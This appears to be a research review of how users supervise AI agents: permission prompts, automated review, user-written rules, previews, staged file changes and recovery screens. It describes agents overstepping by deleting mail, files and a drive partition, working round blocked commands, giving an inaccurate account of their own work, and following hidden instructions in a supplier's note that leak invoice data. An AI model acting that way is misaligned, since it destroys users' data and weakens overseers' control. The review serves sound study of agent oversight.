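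With permission prompts, Claude Code stops at the delete command and shows it to the user. If she allows it, the branches are deleted, so the prompt protects her only if she notices that the command affects the server. If she refuses, she blocks only that command, and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

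Under automated review, Claude Code first checks whether one of the user's own rules covers the command. If none does, the agent can list the branches without review, but the delete command goes to a reviewing model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic leaves out so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A quick check passes most commands, and a slower one reasons about any that look suspicious. Here the reviewer should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the action is irreversible.

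The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer route. The user can still authorise the deletion, but according to Anthropic's documentation, she has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting a shared branch unless she also names the branch.

In Codex, the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox. After a denial, OpenAI instructs the agent to find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, in which 720 went to the reviewer and seven were denied. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

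A standing rule works by matching the command. If a rule blocks deleting branches on the server, a matching command fails before any person or model reviews it. If a rule requires approval, the user gets a prompt even under automated review. But Claude Code compares these rules with the command as the agent wrote it, so a rule against one way of deleting a branch may miss another.

### How carefully people answer prompts

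Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic sees signs of it in Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% figure is weak evidence that users approve requests without paying attention, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. If one request in 300 went beyond the task, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.7% of them. Decisions about plans aren't directly comparable, because a user may turn down a plan just to improve it, a choice Claude Code labels "keep planning". Still, the 39% figure suggests that many users read the plans an agent proposes.

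Users' settings are better evidence that people find prompts tiresome. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A rule for Python is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files too. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users could have an almost unlimited rule.

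62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. As a result, many people who nominally approved each action no longer saw prompts for some of the most powerful ones.

Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make people more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't.

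Hearing about an incident is different from suffering one, and heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers were self-reported. Still, the survey shows a gap that a developer could easily miss after an overstep. Reading the finished code more carefully won't reveal a command that deleted data or opened a password file, because neither action leaves a trace in the code.

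### What the paid testers missed

To measure people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

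The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that automated review had allowed.

These figures imply that 137 commands were stopped by both the testers and the automated reviewer, and 110 by neither. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated review would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

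The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked faster or had different tasks.

Fatigue can't fully explain these approvals, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have correctly reasoned that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. People working on their own projects have more to lose and would probably do better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the reviewer. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive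 than usual.

The experiment's results don't include how often the testers or the reviewer stopped harmless commands. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests provide a partial answer. In March, the company reported that automated review had blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work.

### Real sessions and unclear requests

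Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

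Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they delegated. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each setting has 1,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both settings allowed the same amount of harm. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic had reported harmful sessions as a share of all sessions, flagged or not.

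Automated review also did slightly worse on real oversteps than on the testers' commands. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 agent actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. The company took these actions from sessions where an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the set leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed.

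In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The mailbox owner's "tidy up" could be misread in the same way. Anthropic wrote that automated review is a big improvement for someone who bypasses all permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action before approving it.

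Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let agents run for longer, so independent tests carry extra weight. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of Claude Code's automated review on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open what the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and automated review missed 81% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation.

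Some oversteps went unblocked because the reviewer never saw 36.8% of the actions. These were edits to files in the project folder, which Claude Code allows without review. When agents lacked the usual command for cleaning up leftover resources, they often edited the files that recorded those resources instead, and 92.9% of the oversteps in such tasks went unblocked. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did see, it still missed 70.3% of the oversteps and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions.

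Ji and colleagues chose unusually unclear requests, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April, for instance by showing it whether a command would discard unsaved work. Together the studies suggest that automated review is good at stopping actions that look dangerous in themselves, but much weaker when the right decision depends on what the user meant. Nobody appears to have asked people to review the same ambiguous actions, so we don't know whether approval prompts would have stopped more of them.

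### Everyday tasks and rules that users write themselves

In late October 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default in most Claude apps as well. The company said it had used what it learned from testing to strengthen the feature in all its products, but the figures it published were for Claude Code. Many people who use the other apps aren't programmers, and they are more likely to face an unwanted purchase or message than a dangerous shell command.

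Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared approval prompts, automated review and standing rules in a preregistered experiment. The participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and the analysis covered 113 of them. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport and replying to a dinner invitation. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were oversteps.

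One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The remaining 35 first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first or barred it from acting. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

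All the prompts described the action in plain language. The table gives the share of people who approved each overstep when the assistant asked.

| Overstep | Prompts for every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
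| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who approved every action stopped 59.6% of the oversteps, compared with 53.9% for those with automated review and 39.6% for those with their own standing rules. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules group stopped 20.1 percentage points fewer oversteps than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also stopped 14.5 points fewer than the automated review group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all of the required actions.

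The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 oversteps in total, and their "ask" rules turned 199 of these into prompts. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

"Never" rules blocked 31 oversteps, but also 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For example, a participant who banned all deletion also stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary. This is a good reason to choose "ask" for a broad category. The reason applies less to private information, which none of the day's tasks needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too. They couldn't have known in advance that "never" wouldn't block anything the tasks required.

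#### Why people with rules approved more

People with rules approved more oversteps than people asked to approve every action, but approval fatigue doesn't explain the difference. Those with rules answered fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18) and spent slightly longer on each (about nine seconds, compared with eight).

Participants whose rule for private information was "never" no longer saw prompts to approve reading it, so those who still saw them were probably more permissive to begin with. That would raise the approval rates in the table, but it can't explain why more oversteps went ahead overall, because that total includes everyone in the group. Participants may also have approved more readily because they felt their rules already protected them, an effect called risk compensation. Yan didn't ask people why they approved, so both explanations are guesses.

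Some of the approvals may have been sensible. A person who knowingly accepts $12 travel insurance has authorised it, even though the assistant hadn't been told to offer it. Hardly anyone minded the call to the airport. If that call is excluded, the approval rate falls to 32% for people who saw every prompt and 61% for those with rules.

But people also approved actions they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group was prompted to approve a kind of action they had said the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or approved it because that was convenient at the time.

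Participants couldn't judge their protection by how they felt. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between them.

#### How far the result goes

Participants spent no real money, exposed no real messages, and finished in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were oversteps, far more than in normal use, which probably kept people alert. The four categories were broad, and more people might have decided in advance if they could have set narrower rules, such as one for purchases above a certain price.

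Assignment to the three groups wasn't fully random either. Yan first assigned people at random, then found the rules group too small and put all later recruits into it, so only 16 of its 35 members came from the randomised sample. With those 16 alone, the gap was somewhat larger, with the rules group 25 points below the group that had prompts for every action and 19 below the automated review group, so the extra recruits don't seem to have produced the result.

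### Blocking an action or passing it to a person

Automated review stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 53.9% of the oversteps in Yan's. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven oversteps but could only refer them to the user, who approved 46% of them. Anthropic's reviewer could block a command without asking a person, and Anthropic counted each blocked command as stopped.

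According to Anthropic's figures, the testers refused only 137 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If the reviewer had sent all 937 to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had given the same answers, it would have stopped 13% of the dangerous commands rather than 89%.

Yan's participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt when an automated reviewer had already removed the routine ones, and about eight when they had to approve everything, but they approved slightly more of the oversteps under automated review. Adding another prompt may have little effect unless it includes the reason the action is unusual. The prompts in this study were designed not to recommend an answer.

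Blocking uncertain actions can also stop ones the user needs. The reviewer in Yan's experiment also referred three required actions to the user, including the ride to the airport. If it had blocked all uncertain actions instead, it would have stopped every overstep, but the assistant could have completed at most eight of the 11 required actions. The user would have had to notice the missing ride and authorise it in time. With the reviewer referring these actions to the user, participants completed 96.9% of the required actions.

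When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, which often lets the agent find another way to finish the job. This works well for tidying a programmer's files, which the agent can do in several ways, but less well for booking a ride to the airport, because every way of booking one involves spending money.

Automated review in commercial products still leaves some decisions to the user. Claude Code lists blocked actions so that the user can approve them, and Codex sometimes stops and asks. A user who approves every request will lose some of the protection. But these requests are much rarer than ordinary prompts, and the user can see that a reviewer has already objected.

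### Switching from auto-approve to prompts

After the deletion, the mailbox owner expected to lose about $1.99 per task if nobody checked the assistant's work. Earlier calculations assumed that a check would catch half of all oversteps. The table instead uses the rates from these experiments. It is only a rough guide, because most of the experiments tested coding agents and none used a real mailbox.

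| Setting and source of the catch rate | Oversteps stopped | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 0% | $1.99 |
| Prompts: Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | $1.89 |
| Prompts: all of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $1.72 |
| Prompts: Yan's participants | 59.6% | $0.81 |
| Automated review: ambiguous requests | 19% | $1.61 |
| Automated review: the testers' dangerous commands | 89% | $0.22 |

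Before counting the time she spends answering prompts, she gains between $0.10 and $1.19 per task by switching to them from auto-approve, depending on how well she reads them. Each prompt takes her eight seconds to answer, which costs about 7 cents if her time is worth $0.50 a minute. The switch is worthwhile for tasks with up to about four prompts if she is as attentive as Anthropic's testers, or up to about 18 if she does as well as Yan's participants.

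She would probably do better than the testers in the first days after losing her letters, because a request to delete mail would be hard to overlook. But extra care can fade quickly, and each routine request she approves gives her more practice at clicking "allow". The switch is most useful if prompts are few, in plain language and limited to actions she might refuse.

A user who switches from automated review back to approval prompts could lose protection, even though the change feels like tightening control. In Claude Code, leaving automated review also restores very broad rules that it had set aside, such as one that allows any Python command. Someone who returns to manual approval after an overstep should delete those rules first, or the agent may run the same kind of command again without asking.

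A rule that always blocks the action that caused the damage is usually better than a prompt. The mailbox owner can archive unwanted mail or put it in the trash, so she loses almost nothing by forbidding permanent deletion. If she chose "ask" instead, she would have to decide later, when she may be busy and the request may look reasonable.

She can't write such a rule for everything, because she wants the assistant to send some emails and buy some things. Automated review is a reasonable default for these, with her own approval for the few where a mistake would be very serious. Anthropic similarly advises programmers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The results from Anthropic's testers are a reason to keep that list short enough for her to read each request properly.

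## Which designs help users choose how much autonomy to grant?

To decide which requests deserve a careful look, a user needs to know what an action will do and whether she can reverse it. Most products don't make this easy. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on automated review that users could barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, the researchers couldn't set any permissions. The products did generally let users change their permissions over time, an option largely omitted from the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed.

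### Why one setting suits users poorly

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the mailbox.

| Level | User's role | What the mailbox owner would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Sort the mail herself and ask for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the sorting, edit the plan and take over at any point |
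| 3 | Consultant | Let the assistant plan and sort, and give it feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Step in only when the assistant is stuck or proposes something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Read the log, with an emergency off-switch as her only control |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can ask before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use, so after an overstep a user can tighten control by making the agent ask first or by taking a tool away. They propose this framework but didn't test it with users.

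A single autonomy level for the whole agent would suit the mailbox owner poorly. She could safely be an observer while the assistant adds labels, but she needs to be at least an approver when it deletes mail. With one setting for both, she would have to either leave deletion unsupervised or approve every label. At eight seconds each, approving 3,000 labels would take nearly seven hours.

The students in the OpenClaw experiment wanted the agent to search files without interrupting them but to ask for confirmation before sending an email. Settings could reflect this distinction by grouping actions by their everyday consequences, as Yan's four rule categories did. But someone still has to decide which actions within a group are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for level 4, along with the risk that users approve requests without reading them.

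### Previews and consequences

A preview shows the user the result of an action before it happens. Pochampally and colleagues recommend showing one after the agent has finished preparing any irreversible or outward-facing action and before it acts. For an email, the draft is the preview. Previewing a long task is harder when later steps depend on earlier results, since the agent may have to simulate those steps first. None of the students used a preview, so their support for previews was only a preference.

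A long list of proposed changes can also be a poor preview. *Semantic Commit* (2025), a user study of how people update the instructions an AI system remembers, recommends showing where a change would have effects before suggesting specific edits. For the mailbox, the preview could show that a clean-up would permanently delete 600 messages, including a year of letters from someone the owner often answers. She would be more likely to notice the letters there than among 600 subject lines. The study was about edits to text, so it is only indirect evidence about oversteps.

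Sometimes even an accurate preview of one action isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

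The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It then states the combined effect, that a file made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. A separate monitor keeps the record, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account.

The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

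| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

This experiment measured decisions rather than preferences, although the scenarios were invented. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen.

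Without any checks, the mailbox owner expects to lose $1.99 per task after the deletion. If each task involves one request, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about $0.61 more of that loss, for about $0.14 of extra reading time. But with the screen, participants also refused 5.8 percentage points more of the legitimate requests. At $20 per wrongly stopped task, as in the earlier example, those refusals would cost $1.17, more than the screen saves. The screen would save money overall only if a wrong refusal cost less than about $8.

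People would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds in ordinary use, where oversteps are rare. Still, the calculation is a reason to keep the detailed screen for actions that could do serious damage.

### Checking at intermediate points

In a long task, users also have to decide when to check the agent's work. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use three existing agents. Participants usually checked the final result, traced any error from the beginning, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the work. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

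The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time a task takes. If a user last verified step i and each later step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error comes at step m is

p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p).

For each possible next check, the model adds up the time needed to confirm the result, find an error, redo the affected steps and finish the task, weighting each outcome by its probability. It works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule.

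In one shopping task, the agent took eight steps. Each step had an 87.5% chance of success and took 20 seconds to redo, so there was a 41% chance of an error within the first four steps. If the error came at step two and the user checked only at the end, the agent would have to redo seven steps, which would take 140 seconds. A check after step four would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds.

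In an experiment with a simulated agent, 48 people tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end, using each method for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

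Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. If the agent were more reliable, there would be less time to save, and the model would schedule fewer checks.

The model also measures only time. If the mailbox assistant oversteps once in 300 tasks, the time saved would rarely justify a pause, but redoing the task can't bring back a permanently deleted letter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Users may not choose well where to place these checks on their own. Participants expected shopping to need few checks because it seemed simple, but agents often failed at it.

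### Finding errors in the agent's record

A user may read the record of an agent's past work before deciding whether to give it more freedom. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how well people find errors in such records in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

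After trying several designs, the researchers built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. A green tick marks a requirement as met. In the third study, participants judged the agent's answers to factual questions using this interface and an ordinary record.

Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record.

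When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 without it. The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

These differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, and the researchers didn't ask them to choose permissions. But a user who feels more confident without catching more errors could easily grant too much autonomy, so designers shouldn't treat higher confidence as a sign that a record is working.

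### Learning when to ask

Software could instead use a user's past decisions to infer how much autonomy she wants to grant. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that does this. The researchers first surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

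Hedwig records approvals, refusals and corrections, then uses them to score each proposed action. In the researchers' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary for later review, and those below 0.20 required approval. Fixed rules, such as a ban on changing a particular folder, override the score.

A user can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting everything else. Hedwig then asks about every change of that kind, regardless of what the user approved before. This would suit the mailbox owner, who wants to restrict deletion but not sorting.

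The researchers tested Hedwig only on invented developers. Given a cautious developer's history, Hedwig requested approval for 6 of 11 changes, including all four that a judging model classified as needing it. Claude Code, given similar preferences as written instructions, requested approval for two of those four. Given a permissive developer's history, Hedwig requested approval four times when the judging model classified it as unnecessary. Each result comes from a single run.

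The main danger is that such a system will count approvals given out of fatigue as a preference for fewer check-ins. Hedwig infers this preference when a developer's starting history shows at least 90% approvals. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of prompts and would meet that threshold.

A careful user whose agent rarely oversteps can produce the same record of approvals as a user who never reads the requests. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a system that learned from their approvals would treat such commands as acceptable. It would then ask for approval less often, giving the user fewer chances to correct it.

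Designers could reduce this risk by giving very quick approvals little weight and asking the user to confirm before the agent gets more freedom. Hedwig keeps some checks on security-sensitive files even for permissive users, but it doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone. A system that learns from approvals should never use them to unlock permanent deletion.

### Staging and snapshots

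Another approach lets the agent act but makes its actions provisional. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). Auto-approved actions were a factor in 80 reports and prompts that didn't make an action's effects clear were a factor in 31, with some reports involving both.

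Auto-approved actions featured in 28% of the reports, but about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so these counts don't show how much auto-approve raises the risk. The reports are better evidence about recovery. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse.

The researchers built a file system called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the user's files and has three main features:

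- Staging keeps the agent's changes in a separate area. The agent can work as if it had made them, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes.
- Snapshots save the state after each command and show the agent which files changed, so it can return to an earlier state.
- Progressive permission asks the user when the agent tries to reach a location that no rule covers yet. The user can save the answer as a rule for that location, which applies whatever command the agent uses.

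In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code received 11 routine-looking jobs with hidden destructive effects, such as running a formatting tool that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code reversed the damage itself in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes still needed the user's approval. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other.

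On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Claude Code succeeded on 99% of these tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it.

A script rather than a person answered the requests in these tests, so it is unknown whether users would have spotted the three remaining problems. In one, Claude Code noticed that a command had deleted the project's source folder but assumed this was a normal part of publishing the software, and a tired user might assume the same.

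Staging still makes the user's decision easier because she can judge the agent's actual changes instead of predicting what a command will do. If the mailbox assistant staged its deletions, the owner could grant it more freedom at first and reject the 600 deletions before they became permanent.

### Which harms undo cannot reach

Some actions are only partly reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, which might look like this in a mailbox:

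| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Moving a message back from the trash |
| Compensation | Sending a correction after an unwanted email |
| Difficult recovery | Asking the landlord for copies of deleted letters |
| Irreversible | Having revealed a colleague's private details |

An undo command therefore isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. According to *Can You Undo It?*, safe restoration requires a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a verified recovery method. It must also preserve work done after the copy was made. If the mailbox owner replaced her whole mailbox with last night's backup, she could lose the messages that arrived this morning.

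Agents can also destroy the means of recovery. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. To protect against this, a product must keep its snapshots where the agent can't delete them.

Other harms fall on people who never used the agent. In another case from the same work, an agent exploring a booking system removed someone else from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. Undo also can't reverse the leak of a secret, which happened in 17% of the actual incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified.

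A product has to block actions like these or request approval before the agent takes them. The agent can safely have more freedom where the product can restore everything the agent changes and the user is likely to notice a problem in time.

### What a product could show after the overstep

A screen shown just after an overstep could help with both the immediate recovery and the longer-term changes that Mittal and colleagues asked users about. No published experiment appears to have tested one.

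The closest work is *SecondChance* (2026), which uses simulated users to test how agents recover from their own errors. It checks whether an agent tells the user about the error and acknowledges unfinished work. Under a stricter standard, the agent must also describe its proposed repair and get the user's explicit agreement before making it. This matters because an unrequested repair could be a second overstep.

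For the mailbox, suppose a nightly backup holds 588 of the 600 deleted messages, and the other 12 arrived after it ran. The screen could show:

| Question | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant touch? | It permanently deleted 600 messages, including a year of letters from your landlord. It labelled 3,000 others and sent nothing. |
| What can you restore? | 588 messages from last night's backup. The other 12 have no copy. Restoring won't affect newer mail. |
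| What allowed the deletion? | The assistant had full access to your mailbox, and the default setting let it delete without asking. Your request didn't mention deletion. |
| What could you change? | Block permanent deletion but still allow moving mail to the trash. Sorting will work as before. |

The product should fill in the first two answers from its records and a check of the backup, not from the agent's account, which may be as wrong as the one Replit's agent gave. The third answer should identify default settings as well as the user's choices, so that users don't blame their wording for a permission they never knowingly granted.

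The option to change the setting belongs beside the restore button, because the assistant could still delete the mail again after it is restored. If the deletion came from a lasting fault, as in the earlier example, her expected loss the next time she asked the assistant to tidy up would be about $130. In Gmail, the product could also replace the assistant's full-mailbox permission with a narrower one that doesn't allow permanent deletion.

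The same screen wouldn't work for every overstep. A log can show that the assistant deleted 600 messages, but not whether the owner wanted it to, so she would need a way to open the screen from any past action. A short list of irreversible actions after each session would help her notice a problem. If no available setting would have prevented the overstep, the screen should make that clear and offer a backup or a way to remove the tool.

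To test the screen, researchers could have an agent delete the same files for every participant, then randomly show participants either the screen or a plain error notice. They should record whether people block permanent deletion, whether they keep delegating the sorting, and whether both choices last for several weeks. Willingness to use the agent again would be a poor measure of success because even a trivial control can raise it, as it did with Dietvorst and colleagues' adjustable model.

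Hossain and colleagues' experiment had 20 people in each group. It would have needed about 90 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% of people blocking permanent deletion after the plain notice and 50% after the full screen.
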